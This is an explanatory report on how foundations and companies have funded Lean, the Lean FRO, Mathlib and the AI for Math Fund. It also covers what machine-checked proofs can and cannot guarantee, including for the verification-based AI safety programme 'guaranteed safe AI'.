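# Philanthropic funding of AI for mathematics and its value for verification-based AI safety

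## What is a machine-checked proof, and what would a safety guarantee add to it?

Foundations and individual donors fund AI for mathematics to help people and AI systems produce mathematics that a computer can check. Since 2023 they have paid for Lean, an open-source proof assistant and programming language, for the library of mathematics its users have written in it, and for AI systems that write proofs for Lean to check. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written as code. The donors mostly say they want to advance mathematics. Some AI safety researchers value the same tools because they hope one day to prove that an AI system will stay within stated limits. Others think the money subsidizes AI capability.

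Older systems similar to Lean include Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Mizar. Mathematicians were checking famous theorems by machine well before donors took an interest, including the four colour theorem in 2005 and Kepler's conjecture on the packing of spheres in 2014. Lean 4, the current version, was officially released in July 2023, according to *The State of Lean*, a talk by Lean's chief architect (de Moura, 2026).

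### One theorem, from prose to code

A textbook might prove that the sum of two even numbers is even by writing the numbers as 2m and 2n. Their sum is 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is twice a whole number. The proof doesn't define "even" or mention that it uses the distributive law, but a human reader fills these gaps without noticing them.

Formalization is the rewriting of a definition, statement or proof in a language that a proof assistant can check. Here all three need it. The code below adapts an example from Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Quantifiers and Equality*, a chapter of the textbook on Lean's website, with the names changed:

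```
def IsEven (a : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, a = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even {a b : Nat} (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) :=
  match ha, hb with
  | ⟨m, hm⟩, ⟨n, hn⟩ => ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The top line defines a natural number a as even if there exists a k such that a equals 2 times k. The statement comes next. Given two numbers a and b, evidence `ha` that a is even, and evidence `hb` that b is even, the proof must produce evidence that a + b is even. Everything after `:=` is the proof.

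Evidence that a number is even consists of a second number and a proof that doubling it gives the first. The `match` line unpacks this evidence for a and b, giving m with a proof `hm` that a = 2m, and n with a proof `hn` that b = 2n. The proof then needs the same kind of evidence for a + b. It uses m + n as the second number, which leaves a + b = 2(m + n) to be shown. The instruction `rw`, short for "rewrite", replaces a with 2m and b with 2n, then applies the distributive law, which is called `Nat.mul_add` in Lean's library. Both sides are now 2m + 2n, so the proof is complete.

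If the author had offered m × n instead, they would have had to show that 2m + 2n = 2mn. That equation is false when m and n are both 1, so the proof could not have been completed.

### How the kernel reaches its verdict

In most programming languages, a type describes a kind of data, such as a whole number, a piece of text or a list. Lean also treats mathematical statements as types, and a proof of a statement is a term (an expression in the language) of that type. *Propositions and Proofs*, a chapter of *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, gives two ways of understanding this. On the constructive view, a statement describes the sort of data that would count as a proof of it. The other view regards this as a coding trick, in which a false statement corresponds to an empty type and a true one to a type with a single element. On both views, constructing an element of the type proves the statement.

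An implication becomes a function, so the theorem above takes evidence that a and b are even and returns evidence that a + b is even. Given evidence that 4 and 10 are even, it returns evidence that 14 is even, with 7 as the number to double.

This turns proof checking into type checking, which programmers already knew how to automate. The kernel, the small core of a proof assistant that makes the final decision on whether a proof is valid, works out the submitted term's type and compares it with the type the author declared. The online book *Type Checking in Lean 4* identifies this comparison as the step that determines whether a proof is correct. The kernel may have to calculate along the way. For example, 2 + 3 = 5 needs no argument because both sides reduce to the same number.

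People rarely write full terms. They write the short form shown above, and a large program called the elaborator expands it. Tactics such as `rw` are small programs that construct pieces of the term. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, Lean parses the text, elaborates it, and passes the result to the kernel. A faulty tactic can therefore waste its user's time, but if it builds a bad term, the kernel rejects that term. The kernel is about 8,000 lines of C++ by de Moura's count, and other programmers have written independent kernels in Rust and in Lean itself, so a doubtful user can export a proof and check it with several.

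The kernel's check also doesn't depend on how a proof was found. The kernel treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so a long, ugly proof that a machine found by trial and error is as valid as an elegant one. This is much of why proof assistants and AI work well together.

### What acceptance establishes

When the kernel accepts `even_add_even`, it has established that the statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the file and its imported libraries. For a proof of several thousand lines, this is far stronger assurance than a referee can give, but it leaves several questions open.

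The biggest remaining question is whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose the author had left the 2 out of the definition of even, so that a number a is even if there exists a k with a = k. Every number is then "even", the theorem becomes trivial, and the kernel accepts a proof of it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and the kernel checks only the proof. The same problem occurs in software when a specification is wrong, and it is among the main worries about using proofs for safety.

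Lean can also accept a false theorem because of its axioms, which are statements it takes as true without proof. Users can add their own axioms, and anyone who adds a contradiction can then prove that 1 = 0. The kernel will pass the proof because the conclusion does follow from the axiom. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof while its author works on something else. Lean's editor shows a double check mark beside a finished theorem even if an earlier result it depends on contains a `sorry`. A separate command exposes such gaps by listing every axiom behind a theorem. For an ordinary, complete proof, it lists at most the three standard axioms of Lean's logic.

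Finally, the user trusts that the logic is consistent, the hardware works, and the kernel has no soundness bug, which is a fault that lets it accept a proof of a false statement.

### Mathlib, autoformalization and AI provers

The proof above used the distributive law from a library, and serious mathematics relies on far more library results. Mathlib is the community-built library of mathematics formalized in Lean. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026), a talk by a mathematician at the University of Bonn, gives its size as 285,000 theorems about 135,000 definitions, many of them automatically generated, from 770 contributors. Twenty-eight maintainers decide what goes in. Mathlib is deliberately one connected library, so that a result in one field can use definitions from any other.

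Formalization by hand is slow. Rothgang gives the example of Carleson's theorem, a hard result about when Fourier series converge. Formalizing it took 28 contributors and 35,000 to 40,000 lines of new Lean code, working from a detailed prose proof written for the purpose. Many people can contribute to such projects, including undergraduates and people from outside the field, because nobody has to check a stranger's proof by eye.

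AI can be used at two points in the even-number theorem. The first is autoformalization, in which an AI system translates ordinary mathematical prose into formal language. Given "the sum of two even numbers is even", it would write the Lean definition and statement, and perhaps the proof as well. The second is proving. An AI prover writes formal proofs for a proof assistant to check, so here it would receive everything up to `:=` and supply the rest. Its incorrect attempts do no harm because the kernel rejects them.

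Lean cannot check whether an autoformalizer has translated a statement correctly. If the autoformalizer mistranslates "even", the result is valid Lean code for a different theorem. Rothgang points out that, for formalized papers in general, a reviewer who no longer needs to read the proofs would still need to read the definitions.

AI systems have already moved well past exercises like this one. Rothgang's list of notable AI formalization projects includes the Green–Tao theorem on primes, de Branges' proof of the Bieberbach conjecture and the odd order theorem in group theory, with work under way on the classification of finite simple groups. He doesn't say in the list how much people helped. He also mentions Tau Ceti, a library of formal mathematics that AI generates on Mathlib's foundations. In deciding how much checking a proof needs, Lean's documentation, The Lean Language Reference,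 puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead.

### From theorems to programs

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so a theorem in Lean can be about a program. A specification is a formal statement of what a program or system must do or must never do, and formal verification is a machine-checked proof that the program or system meets its specification. Some writers use "formal verification" more broadly. The introduction to *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* also applies the term to ordinary theorems, because once hardware or software has been described mathematically, proving it correct is just theorem proving.

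Sorting a list makes a good small case. What should a sorting function do? An obvious answer is that the output should be in order, but a function that ignores its input and always returns an empty list satisfies that. So the output must also be a rearrangement of the input, with nothing lost, added or duplicated. That condition alone would be too weak as well, since a function that returns the list untouched satisfies it. Both together, for lists of natural numbers, look like this in Lean:

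```
def SortsNumbers (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ l : List Nat, List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (f l) ∧ List.Perm (f l) l
```

A function f satisfies `SortsNumbers` if, for every list l, f(l) is a permutation of l and each element of f(l) is less than or equal to every element after it. Verifying a particular program means giving a term whose type is `SortsNumbers` applied to that program. The kernel checks this term in the same way as the proof about even numbers. The proof covers all of the infinitely many possible lists, while a test suite can try only some of them.

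Lean's standard library contains such a program, a merge sort, and the proofs about it are in *Init.Data.List.Sort.Lemmas*. Merge sort cuts a list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the two sorted halves by repeatedly taking whichever front element should come first. The key lemma is that merging two sorted lists gives a sorted list. Another lemma is that merging neither loses nor adds elements. A list with one element or none is already in order, so the result for longer lists follows by building up from shorter ones.

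The library's theorems are stated for any type of element and any comparison, but the guarantee that the output is in order holds only if the comparison is transitive and total. Transitive means that if a may come before b, and b before c, then a may come before c. Total means that of any two elements, at least one may come before the other. The merge step relies on transitivity because it compares only the two front elements and infers that the one it picks may also come before everything behind the other. That inference fails for a comparison like that of rock, paper and scissors, so the theorem doesn't apply. The guarantee that the output is a rearrangement of the input holds for any comparison. Less-than-or-equal on numbers is transitive and total, so users who sort numbers get both guarantees.

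A specification also doesn't constrain anything its author left out. `SortsNumbers` sets no limit on running time or memory, and it doesn't require the sort to be stable, which means keeping tied elements in their original order. Stability matters when someone sorts a table by one column and then by another, and Lean's library has separate theorems proving it for merge sort.

The program in the proof can also differ from the program that runs. The definitions in Lean's *Init.Data.List.Sort.Basic* exist for verification, and Lean substitutes faster versions when the code runs. The documentation describes the substitute for the merging step as proven equivalent. Trusting a theorem about a Lean program requires trusting only the kernel and the logic behind it. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that relying on the compiled program also requires trusting that any substituted code matches the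 original, that Lean's compiler preserves the program's meaning when translating it to C, that the C compiler does the same when translating it to machine code, and that the hardware executes the result faithfully. These assumptions are reasonable in most settings, but the proof does not cover them.

A guarantee about an AI system would need counterparts to all this, for something much more complicated than a list. It would need a specification of harm, which states formally the outcomes that the system must never bring about. It would also need a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, because harm depends on what happens after the program produces its output. Finally, it would need a checkable proof that the system satisfies the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. "Guaranteed safe AI" proposes this arrangement.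 It is the best-known programme in verification-based safety, the approach to AI safety that seeks proofs or proof-like guarantees of this kind.

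## What has the Lean Focused Research Organization been paid to build?

Since July 2023, the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), a nonprofit funded by donations, has maintained the kernel, tactics and sorting lemmas described above. It publishes detailed plans, but most of its donors have not published how much they gave.

### From Microsoft Research to a nonprofit

Lean began in 2013 at Microsoft Research. According to de Moura in *How the Lean language brings math to coding and coding to math*, the original goal was to close the gap between automated theorem provers, which search for proofs themselves, and interactive ones, which check proofs that a person builds step by step. In 2023 de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich, another Lean developer, founded the Lean FRO to take over the work. The Lean FRO (2023) announced its launch on 25 July.

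A focused research organization, or FRO, is a nonprofit team that works for a few years on one piece of scientific infrastructure. According to MIT's account for its alumni, the idea came out of conversations among researchers who were mostly mapping the brain in Ed Boyden's lab. Adam Marblestone, a former research scientist at MIT, co-founded the nonprofit Convergent Research in 2021 to launch such teams. According to its *Get involved*, Convergent Research looks for donors and matches them with teams rather than funding the teams directly. According to its *About FROs*, an FRO usually receives an initial grant of $20–50 million for three to seven years of full-time work towards clear milestones.

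The argument for the FRO model is that some useful work suits neither universities nor companies. The Federation of American Scientists, which wants the US government to fund FROs, says that projects often go undone when they need scale and coordination but offer no immediate profit. *Convergent Research* (2023), the Sloan Foundation's summary of a grant for Lean, applies the same reasoning to proof assistants. Lean already had famous admirers, including the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, who had used it to check a proof he found hard to follow himself. It still needed a lot of work on automation, ease of use and large projects. Sloan's staff wrote that they had learned years earlier how badly academic structures and incentives suit such tasks, but they gave no examples. The claim is plausible, since clearer error messages and faster builds help every user but rarely count as thesis research.

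The donors also expected Lean to stop needing their money. The founding announcement set a five-year mission, ending in mid-2028, to make Lean self-sustaining. Sloan's summary describes the planned exit as a nonprofit Lean Foundation, and the Lean FRO's first roadmap named the Rust and Linux foundations as models. Both get much of their funding from companies that use the software. The Lean FRO repeated the foundation plan in its second roadmap and left it out of the next two, although its mission statement still gives self-sustainability as the long-term aim.

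### Who has paid

| Donor | When the support became public | Amount for the Lean FRO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simons Foundation International | July 2023 | Not published |
| Alfred P. Sloan Foundation | 2023 | $1,967,868 |
| Richard Merkin | July 2023 | Not published |
| Founders Pledge | 2024 | Not published |
| Alex Gerko | July 2025 | $5 million |
| Amazon | 2026 | Not published |

The two published amounts come to just under $7 million. Amazon Science's *Amazon is investing in the Lean Focused Research Organization* calls Amazon's contribution the largest single donation in the FRO's history but gives no figure. If that comparison includes Gerko's gift, Amazon has committed more than $5 million, and the total since 2023 is at least $12 million. It could be much higher, because Simons has supported the FRO from the start. Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give away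 part of their wealth, was among the donors the FRO thanked after its first year, but Convergent Research's *Lean FRO* doesn't list it as a current supporter, so its support may have been temporary.

Amazon's motives differ from those of Sloan, which paid to make mathematics more reliable, searchable and accessible. Amazon's announcement is about AI agents that move money and approve claims, for which the company considers ordinary testing insufficient. Amazon already uses Lean in several products, and it wants the core work to happen outside the company so that customers, auditors and regulators can inspect the tools behind a proof. It also employs de Moura, the FRO's chief architect, and a 2024 list of the FRO's advisers included a second person from Amazon Web Services. Amazon's funding looks more like a company paying for a shared tool it depends on than like a foundation's grant, and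 it may be a first sign of the funding model that the Rust and Linux comparison implies.

Alex Gerko, who founded the algorithmic trading firm XTX Markets, gave $10 million in July 2025, half to the Lean FRO and half to found the Mathlib Initiative inside Renaissance Philanthropy, the nonprofit that also runs the AI for Math Fund. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's announcement, *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*, the Lean FRO's half pays for an easier interface that connects formal mathematics with the informal prose mathematicians normally write. The announcement also presents a larger formal library as data and infrastructure for future AI tools that could help discover theorems or solve problems in science, engineering and finance.

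According to de Moura, by January 2026 the FRO had turned its half into a three-year programme with a principal engineer and four senior engineers. The engineers work on Verso, a tool for writing books and papers with machine-checked Lean code, and on the Workbench, which runs Lean in a web browser without installation. Convergent Research describes the goal as a single environment in which a mathematician mixes prose, ordinary notation and Lean, and gets both a machine-checked proof and a conventional-looking paper.

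### What changed in Lean

In its first year the Lean FRO hired eleven people, closed 406 reported issues and merged 1,545 changes to the code. Among the five measures of success it had chosen, monthly active users rose by 49%, the number of courses using Lean by 89%, and the number of packages, which are reusable Lean libraries, by 372%.

The results on the other two measures were weaker. The time needed to check a million lines of Lean was harder to reduce than the team had expected. The overhead factor, which is the length of a proof in Lean divided by its length in prose, was often above 20, and the first roadmap aimed to bring it down to 5 or less. After a year the team concluded that it couldn't calculate this factor reliably and began looking for a replacement. The team also reported repeated slowdowns in Mathlib and a backlog of technical debt, meaning old design choices that make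 later work harder. The first-year figures are good evidence that more people were using Lean, but not that formal proofs had become easier to write.

De Moura's figures for 2025 are more useful. Opening all of Mathlib took 6 GB of memory before that year's changes and 3 GB after. He presents this alongside a new module system, which separates the parts of a file that other files can use from the parts that are private. If a programmer changes only the private parts, Lean doesn't need to recheck everything that depends on the file.

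The number of processor instructions needed to build Mathlib also fell in each of six releases that de Moura lists, by between 2.2% and 9.7%. Compounded, these cuts come to about 21%, but the net saving may be smaller because he lists only releases that improved the figure. Most of the largest cut came from a single change by an outside contributor, Jovan Gerbscheid, and without that change the total is about 14%. Instruction counts miss part of the gain in speed. Lean can now process parts of a file in parallel, so a user with many processor cores waits less for the same amount of work.

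The FRO has also built two tactics that find proofs automatically. The first, `bv_decide`, handles the fixed-width numbers that computers use. Arithmetic on these numbers wraps round, so with 8 bits 200 + 100 gives 44. This means x + y can be smaller than x, and programmers who forget this write bugs.

`bv_decide` turns such a claim into a circuit of simple logic gates, then runs an outside program, CaDiCaL, to search for input bits that make the claim false. If none exist, CaDiCaL produces a certificate, a record of the reasoning that rules them out. A checker that the FRO has proved correct in Lean then goes through the certificate. The user doesn't have to trust CaDiCaL, because a wrong certificate won't pass the checker.

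According to de Moura, `bv_decide` solves 96% of the bit-vector problems in SMT-LIB, a standard collection for testing such tools. The best solver, Bitwuzla, solves 99%, so `bv_decide` leaves about four times as many problems unsolved. But Bitwuzla doesn't come with a machine-checked proof of its own correctness, and 96% is still a good result for a user who needs a proof as well as an answer.

The second tactic, `grind`, came out in August 2025 and covers more general reasoning. De Moura compares it to a whiteboard that several engines share. For example, a proof might have a = b and f(b) = 3 available and need f(a) + 1 = 4. One engine uses a = b to derive f(a) = f(b), and an arithmetic solver then proves the goal. For harder goals, another engine searches for known theorems that match the expressions already on the board. By January 2026 Mathlib's authors had used `grind` more than 2,800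 times, which shows that they find it useful, though the count doesn't measure how hard the goals were.

The standard library also gained proofs about two common structures for looking up values by key, along with tools for networking and for running tasks at the same time. In its third roadmap, the Lean FRO promised a release candidate of version 1.0 and a stable library by July 2026, but its plan for the following autumn and winter is only to bring the basic parts "close to stabilization". Other goals have slipped too. The first roadmap included an automatic formatter for Lean code, which the FRO still plans to ship. Deeper improvements to the compiler, due in the third year, will now start at the beginning of 2027 after more design work.

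### Paid reviewers for Mathlib

Mathlib's problem was a shortage of the volunteers who reviewed every contribution. It had only 53 reviewers for 650 contributors, according to Rothgang's *Growing mathlib*. By late 2025 about 300 proposed changes were waiting, and the median wait was around two weeks. The Mathlib Initiative considers this queue the main limit on the library's growth.

Reviewers are the bottleneck even though Lean checks the proofs. They spend their time on what Lean's kernel can't check, such as whether a definition is the right one, whether a theorem is general enough for others to reuse, and whether it belongs in the library. A poor definition can cause trouble for everyone who builds on it.

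In its roadmap for October 2025 to September 2026, the Initiative planned to spend its money on a professional editorial team of research mathematicians. They would read each proposal first, judge its scope and direction, and pass it to the right expert. By September 2026, the Initiative aimed for contributors to get a response within one week in 90% of review rounds. Each round is timed from when a contributor submits a change or finishes answering earlier comments until the next response. A difficult contribution could therefore meet the target in every round and still take months to be accepted.

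The same roadmap includes tools for extracting AI training data from Mathlib. It also includes a way to coordinate versions, because a project often can't use two libraries that depend on different versions of Mathlib. Oliver Nash, who was helping to set up the Initiative, said on the Lean community's chat forum that it could stay a programme of Renaissance Philanthropy indefinitely or become an independent nonprofit (Nash and Tooby-Smith, 2025).

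### How the goals have shifted

The Lean FRO planned a year at a time until mid-2026. Its latest roadmap covers only September 2026 to February 2027, because the team thinks its field is changing too quickly for a longer commitment. For example, in its second roadmap the FRO promised critical support for Kevin Buzzard's long-term project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a Lean formalization of the theorem, according to the timeline on the Lean FRO's website.

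| | Aug 2023 – Jul 2024 | Aug 2024 – Jul 2025 | Aug 2025 – Jul 2026 | Sep 2026 – Feb 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Shorter formal proofs | Room for Mathlib to grow to 10 million lines | Less technical debt in Mathlib; better writing tools | Faster checking of Mathlib; papers and courses written with the new tools |
| Software verification | Standard library with proofs | Bit-vector solver and `grind` | Notation for verified programs; case studies | Completion of that notation; tools for outside verification teams |
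| Trust in the checker | No separate goal | No separate goal | No separate goal | Routine rechecking with several kernels |
| Support for AI | Data extraction and a training environment | Datasets for partners; a chat assistant | No separate goal | lean-beam, Tau Ceti, Hex and Palomar |

Mathematics has stayed on the list throughout, but the FRO serves it mostly by making Lean faster and easier to use. Mathlib had 1.56 million lines in June 2024, so a target of 10 million lines meant preparing Lean for a library more than six times as large.

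The Lean FRO's work on software verification became more ambitious in its third year. A new notation lets a programmer write a program together with the conditions it must meet. Lean generates the mathematical statements that must be true for the program to meet those conditions, and the programmer proves them, ideally using `grind` or `bv_decide` for most of the proof work. In January 2026 de Moura said he wanted Lean to become the best platform for verified software.

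The FRO took longer to make trust in the checker a goal of its own. In the first roadmap, the team promised extreme care with a new interpreter because users would have to trust its thousand or so lines of code. In the second, the kernel work was mainly about speed. By January 2026, de Moura was presenting a public contest for independent kernels and a tool for judging proofs from untrusted sources. In the latest roadmap, the FRO wants every user to routinely recheck proofs with other kernels.

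The most striking change is in the AI goals. Machine learning was eighteenth on the first list of deliverables, which included tools for extracting data from Lean and for letting AI systems practise using Lean. The team said it would leave training models to others. In the second year it planned to supply datasets to partners such as the French AI company Mistral. The third roadmap had no AI section. In the latest one, AI comes up under five of the eight headings, and the FRO has started running its own AI projects.

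AI agents account for a growing share of the use of `grind` and `bv_decide`, so the FRO now wants its error messages and documentation to work as well for agents as for people. It had planned a debugger since the first roadmap but has decided not to invest in one for now, because it thinks agents are already very good at finding and fixing bugs.

*Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes an experiment that probably encouraged this. Over a weekend, ten AI agents built a small programming language inside Lean, with five compiler optimizations and 52 complete theorems about it, in roughly 7,400 lines. De Moura wrote none of the code. When one agent got stuck, he told it to read the documentation for `grind`, which was enough to get it working again. But he created Lean and chose the task, so it isn't clear how well the approach would work for someone with less knowledge of Lean.

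The main tool the FRO is building for agents is lean-beam, a small program that passes requests between an AI agent and Lean. Its developers describe it as experimental beta software and not an official FRO product. The FRO's latest roadmap includes plans to stabilize it and distribute it with Lean, because customers have asked for agent tools that are available everywhere.

Hex, one of the three AI projects, is a family of verified libraries for computational algebra. People write the specifications, and AI agents write the programs and prove that they meet the specifications. The FRO considers the results competitive with the best unverified software, though it gives no figures in the roadmap.

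Palomar is a public registry of results that Lean has checked. It records the exact statement of each theorem, the libraries it depends on and reviewers' comments. Kim Morrison, who leads much of the FRO's work on AI, launched it in August 2026. According to Palomar's instructions for contributors, a successful check doesn't show that a result is new, important or faithful to the paper it came from.

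Tau Ceti, the library of AI-written mathematics that Rothgang mentioned, is being incubated jointly by the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative. It takes almost the opposite approach to the Initiative's paid editors. People choose what to formalize and write the review criteria, while AI systems write and review all the mathematics. Under these criteria, the AI reviewers look for mistranslated definitions and vacuous theorems. The organizers accept that AI-written definitions start out untrustworthy, but hope that trust will grow as people and AI systems prove more theorems that use them. They leave careful curation to Mathlib, whose contributors can adopt anything they like from Tau Ceti.

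Tau Ceti depends less on the donors' money than the FRO's other work does, because contributors pay for the AI systems that write their proofs. The organizers cover the cost of reviews for individual contributors for now, but they admit they barely have the budget for it and want large contributors to take it over by donating money or computing. They also worry that the price of the best commercial models will shut some mathematicians out, and they haven't settled on a remedy.

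## What do the AI for Math Fund and other mathematics donors pay for?

Renaissance Philanthropy's AI for Math Fund supports dozens of small teams, most of them in universities. Its founding donor is XTX Markets, Alex Gerko's trading firm, which uses machine learning to forecast prices. Gerko gave separately to Lean and Mathlib. XTX's charitable giving focuses on mathematics education and research.

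### How the fund grew

Renaissance Philanthropy and XTX Markets (2024) launched the AI for Math Fund in December 2024 with $9.2 million for new AI tools. Constantin (2024), writing for the fund in *AI for Math Fund announcement*, encouraged people working on AI for proof assistants "or other formal verification tools" to apply. Applicants had about five weeks to submit a short proposal. According to the Human Computation Institute, one of the winners, the fund received 280 submissions, and so many were good that XTX doubled its contribution. In September 2025 the fund announced $18 million for 29 projects.

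About one in ten submissions won a grant, and the average grant was roughly $620,000. The original budget would have covered only about 15 projects of that size, so around half of the winners probably got grants only because the budget was doubled.

The fund grew again in March 2026, when Renaissance Philanthropy (2026) announced another $13.5 million, bringing its total to $31.5 million. The release is dated 5 March 2025, which must be a mistake, because it describes the 2025 winners and gives an application deadline of 30 March 2026. Of the new money, $10.5 million is for a second round of grants and $3 million is for micro-grants and other efforts to build the field. If second-round grants are about as large as the first ones, there will be about 17. Decisions were due in August 2026, but Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* lists no winners beyond the first 29.

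### The rules

Second-round grants provide $100,000 to $1 million for 12 to 24 months of work. The first round had the same upper limits. Individuals and teams anywhere in the world can apply. Winners must make all their code, datasets and research outputs openly available and put preprints in public repositories. Anyone, including AI companies looking for training data, can therefore inspect and reuse the results.

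The fund also looks for projects that could advance the whole field and are "less likely to happen in a business-as-usual scenario". The second criterion is hard to apply because large companies are also building provers.

XTX Markets (2024) listed four categories in the first call:

- production-grade software tools, such as AI for autoformalization, for generating proofs, and for the synthesis of verifiable code
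- open datasets of theorems, proofs and mathematical problems
- field building, such as textbooks and courses
- high-risk ideas that could lead to a breakthrough

Verifiable code comes with a proof, or is at least written in a form that makes a proof practical. Tom Kalil, the chief executive of Renaissance Philanthropy, mentioned it again in the launch release as one of three things that AI and mathematics could advance together, along with fundamental mathematics and "the reasoning capability of AI systems". People who see the money as a subsidy to AI capability can therefore point to better reasoning by AI systems as a declared benefit from the start. AI safety didn't appear among the aims.

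Smaller seed grants of up to $100,000 support work at an earlier stage, covering prototypes, datasets, experiments with tools, and events. The fund reviews seed grant applications as they come in. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Summer Fellowship*, the fund also planned to place seven students with winning teams in 2026. Each fellow receives $20,000 to $30,000 for ten weeks, so the stipends would total at most $210,000.

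### What the 2025 winners produce

The fund describes its first portfolio under five themes, among them dataset development and "high-ambition moonshots". These themes reflect ambition more than what each team will deliver. Renaissance Philanthropy's page of 2025 winners, *AI for Math Fund*, lists 28 titles, one fewer than the number of awards. The table below sorts these 28 by main product.

| Main product | Projects | Titles, some of them shortened |
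| --- | --- | --- |
| Provers and autoformalizers | 9 | An AI-Focused Tactic for Language Learning; A Principled Approach to Proof Search; A Structured Representation of Tactics; Bridging Complexity and Automation; Constraining LLMs for Theorem Proving; Document-Level Autoformalization; GNN-SMT; Learning to do Math with Vampires and Spiders; Towards Automated Mathematical Discovery |
| Tools for mathematicians | 6 | BRIDGE; Bridging Proof and Computation; Copilots for Isabelle; Domain Specific Documentation for Mathlib; LeanAide; Scalable Theorem Proving via Mathematical Databases |
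| Training data and benchmarks | 4 | A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements; Dynamic and Scalable Math Benchmarks; Databases of Structured Motivated Proofs; Mathbench |
| Teaching | 1 | LeanTutor |
| Program verification | 1 | Lattice-Theoretic Reasoning of Reactive Programs |
| Unclear, or none of these | 7 | DEEPER; Game Over or QED?; Leaning and Rocq'ing; New Categorical and Topological Foundations For AI and Machine Learning; Polymath Plus; Sketchpad; Vellum |

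Eight projects are classified from their published descriptions and thirteen from their titles alone. Benchmarks count as data because developers can use the test problems to train models as well as to measure progress. The categories can overlap. For example, a program that translates research papers into Lean is both an autoformalizer and a tool for mathematicians.

Of the 21 projects with a clear class, 13 produce provers, autoformalizers or data, all of which help AI systems do formal mathematics. Only one is about program verification, although the first call included verifiable code. Even if all seven unclear projects were also about program verification, that category would still make up less than a third of the 28. No project title mentions proving anything about an AI system.

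Most of this work uses Lean. Morrison (2025), in *AI for Math fund projects*, counted 17 project abstracts that mention Lean, then acknowledged missing LeanAide and LeanTutor, which brings the count to 19 of 29. In the same discussion, Leni Aniva, whose team won a grant, said the fund seemed to have altered the team's text before publishing it. The published descriptions may therefore reflect the fund's view of a project as well as the researchers'.

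### Teaching machines to read mathematics

Kevin Buzzard's team at Imperial College London, which is producing one of the four datasets, will formalize the statements, but not the proofs, of hundreds of research-level theorems from many areas of mathematics. Imperial's *Generous donation to advance AI for mathematics* describes a plan to recruit four postgraduate researchers for this work.

Stating a modern theorem in Lean can be hard even without proving it, because the writer must first formalize every definition the theorem uses, and few people can do this reliably at research level. The dataset gives provers harder targets and gives autoformalizers expert translations to learn from.

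The *Document-Level Autoformalization* project at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, aims to translate whole research papers into Lean. This is harder than translating one theorem at a time, because a paper may introduce a symbol on page 3, add an assumption on page 8, and rely on both on page 20 without repeating them. According to EPFL's *Advancing Mathematics with AI* (2025), the team combines language models with symbolic reasoning and bases its framework on Lean blueprints. A blueprint is a prose plan of a proof, broken into small steps, each linked to its Lean counterpart and to the steps it depends on. It lets a human or machine translator work on one step without losing track of the rest.

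Maryna Viazovska, a Fields medallist on the EPFL team, proved in 2016 which arrangement of spheres is densest in eight dimensions, which gives the team an unusually good test case. In April 2026 the team released a report on formalizing her proof through a mix of human work and autoformalization with Gauss, an AI system from the company Math, Inc. Part of the automation in the project's most visible result therefore came from outside the project.

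EPFL also lists a paper on learning to predict Lean's feedback, so that graphics processors can sift through candidate proofs quickly. Provers generate many failed attempts for each success, so a fast filter could save a lot of computing, provided Lean still checks the proofs that pass. The VeriCodeGen workshop at NeurIPS 2026 accepted the paper, so the project's techniques may also be useful for verified code.

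Autoformalization also fails at a more basic level. Eleonora Giunchiglia's project at Imperial, *Constraining LLMs for Theorem Proving*, is motivated by the fact that even the best models have only modest success at writing syntactically correct Lean statements. According to Renaissance Philanthropy, her team will build new neural modules to address this. The full title includes the phrase "guaranteed autoformalization". If this guarantee covers only syntax, it would save time and avoid wasted attempts, but it wouldn't catch mistranslations.

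LeanTutor uses the same technique to tutor undergraduates. It formalizes a student's prose proof, checks it, and uses the result to suggest a next step. A mistranslation could lead the tutor to reject a correct proof or approve a wrong one, and a beginner would have trouble noticing the error.

### Connecting proof assistants to other mathematical software

Proof assistants can't use a great deal of the knowledge that mathematicians have stored, including the L-Functions and Modular Forms Database (LMFDB), an online encyclopedia of number theory. According to MIT News' *MIT affiliates win AI for Math grants to accelerate mathematical discovery*, the LMFDB contains more than a billion concrete statements, thousands of times the number of theorems in Mathlib. David Roe and Andrew Sutherland of MIT and Chris Birkbeck of the University of East Anglia are using their grant to link the LMFDB to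 Mathlib.

They will write formal definitions of what the database contains and make its entries available inside Mathlib as assertions that nobody has yet formally proved. A mathematician or an AI agent can then search these facts and prove only the ones that a finished argument needs, rather than all billion. Roe argues for this approach because an agent might want to consider far more facts during a search than appear in the final proof.

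Sutherland's example comes from Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. At a crucial point, Wiles needed to know that a particular curve, X₀(15), has only finitely many rational points (points whose coordinates are fractions), and that none of them corresponds to a semistable elliptic curve, the kind his argument was about. Algebra software confirms this easily, but proving it with pencil and paper isn't realistic, and formalizing it may not be easy either.

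Until someone proves the borrowed facts, a proof that uses them depends on the database being right. Lean's command for listing the axioms behind a theorem should reveal this dependency, but only to users who run it. The connection also depends on definitions. Birkbeck wrote, in the discussion Morrison had started, that the team's first priority on the Mathlib side was to define the elliptic curves, number fields and modular forms that the database describes.

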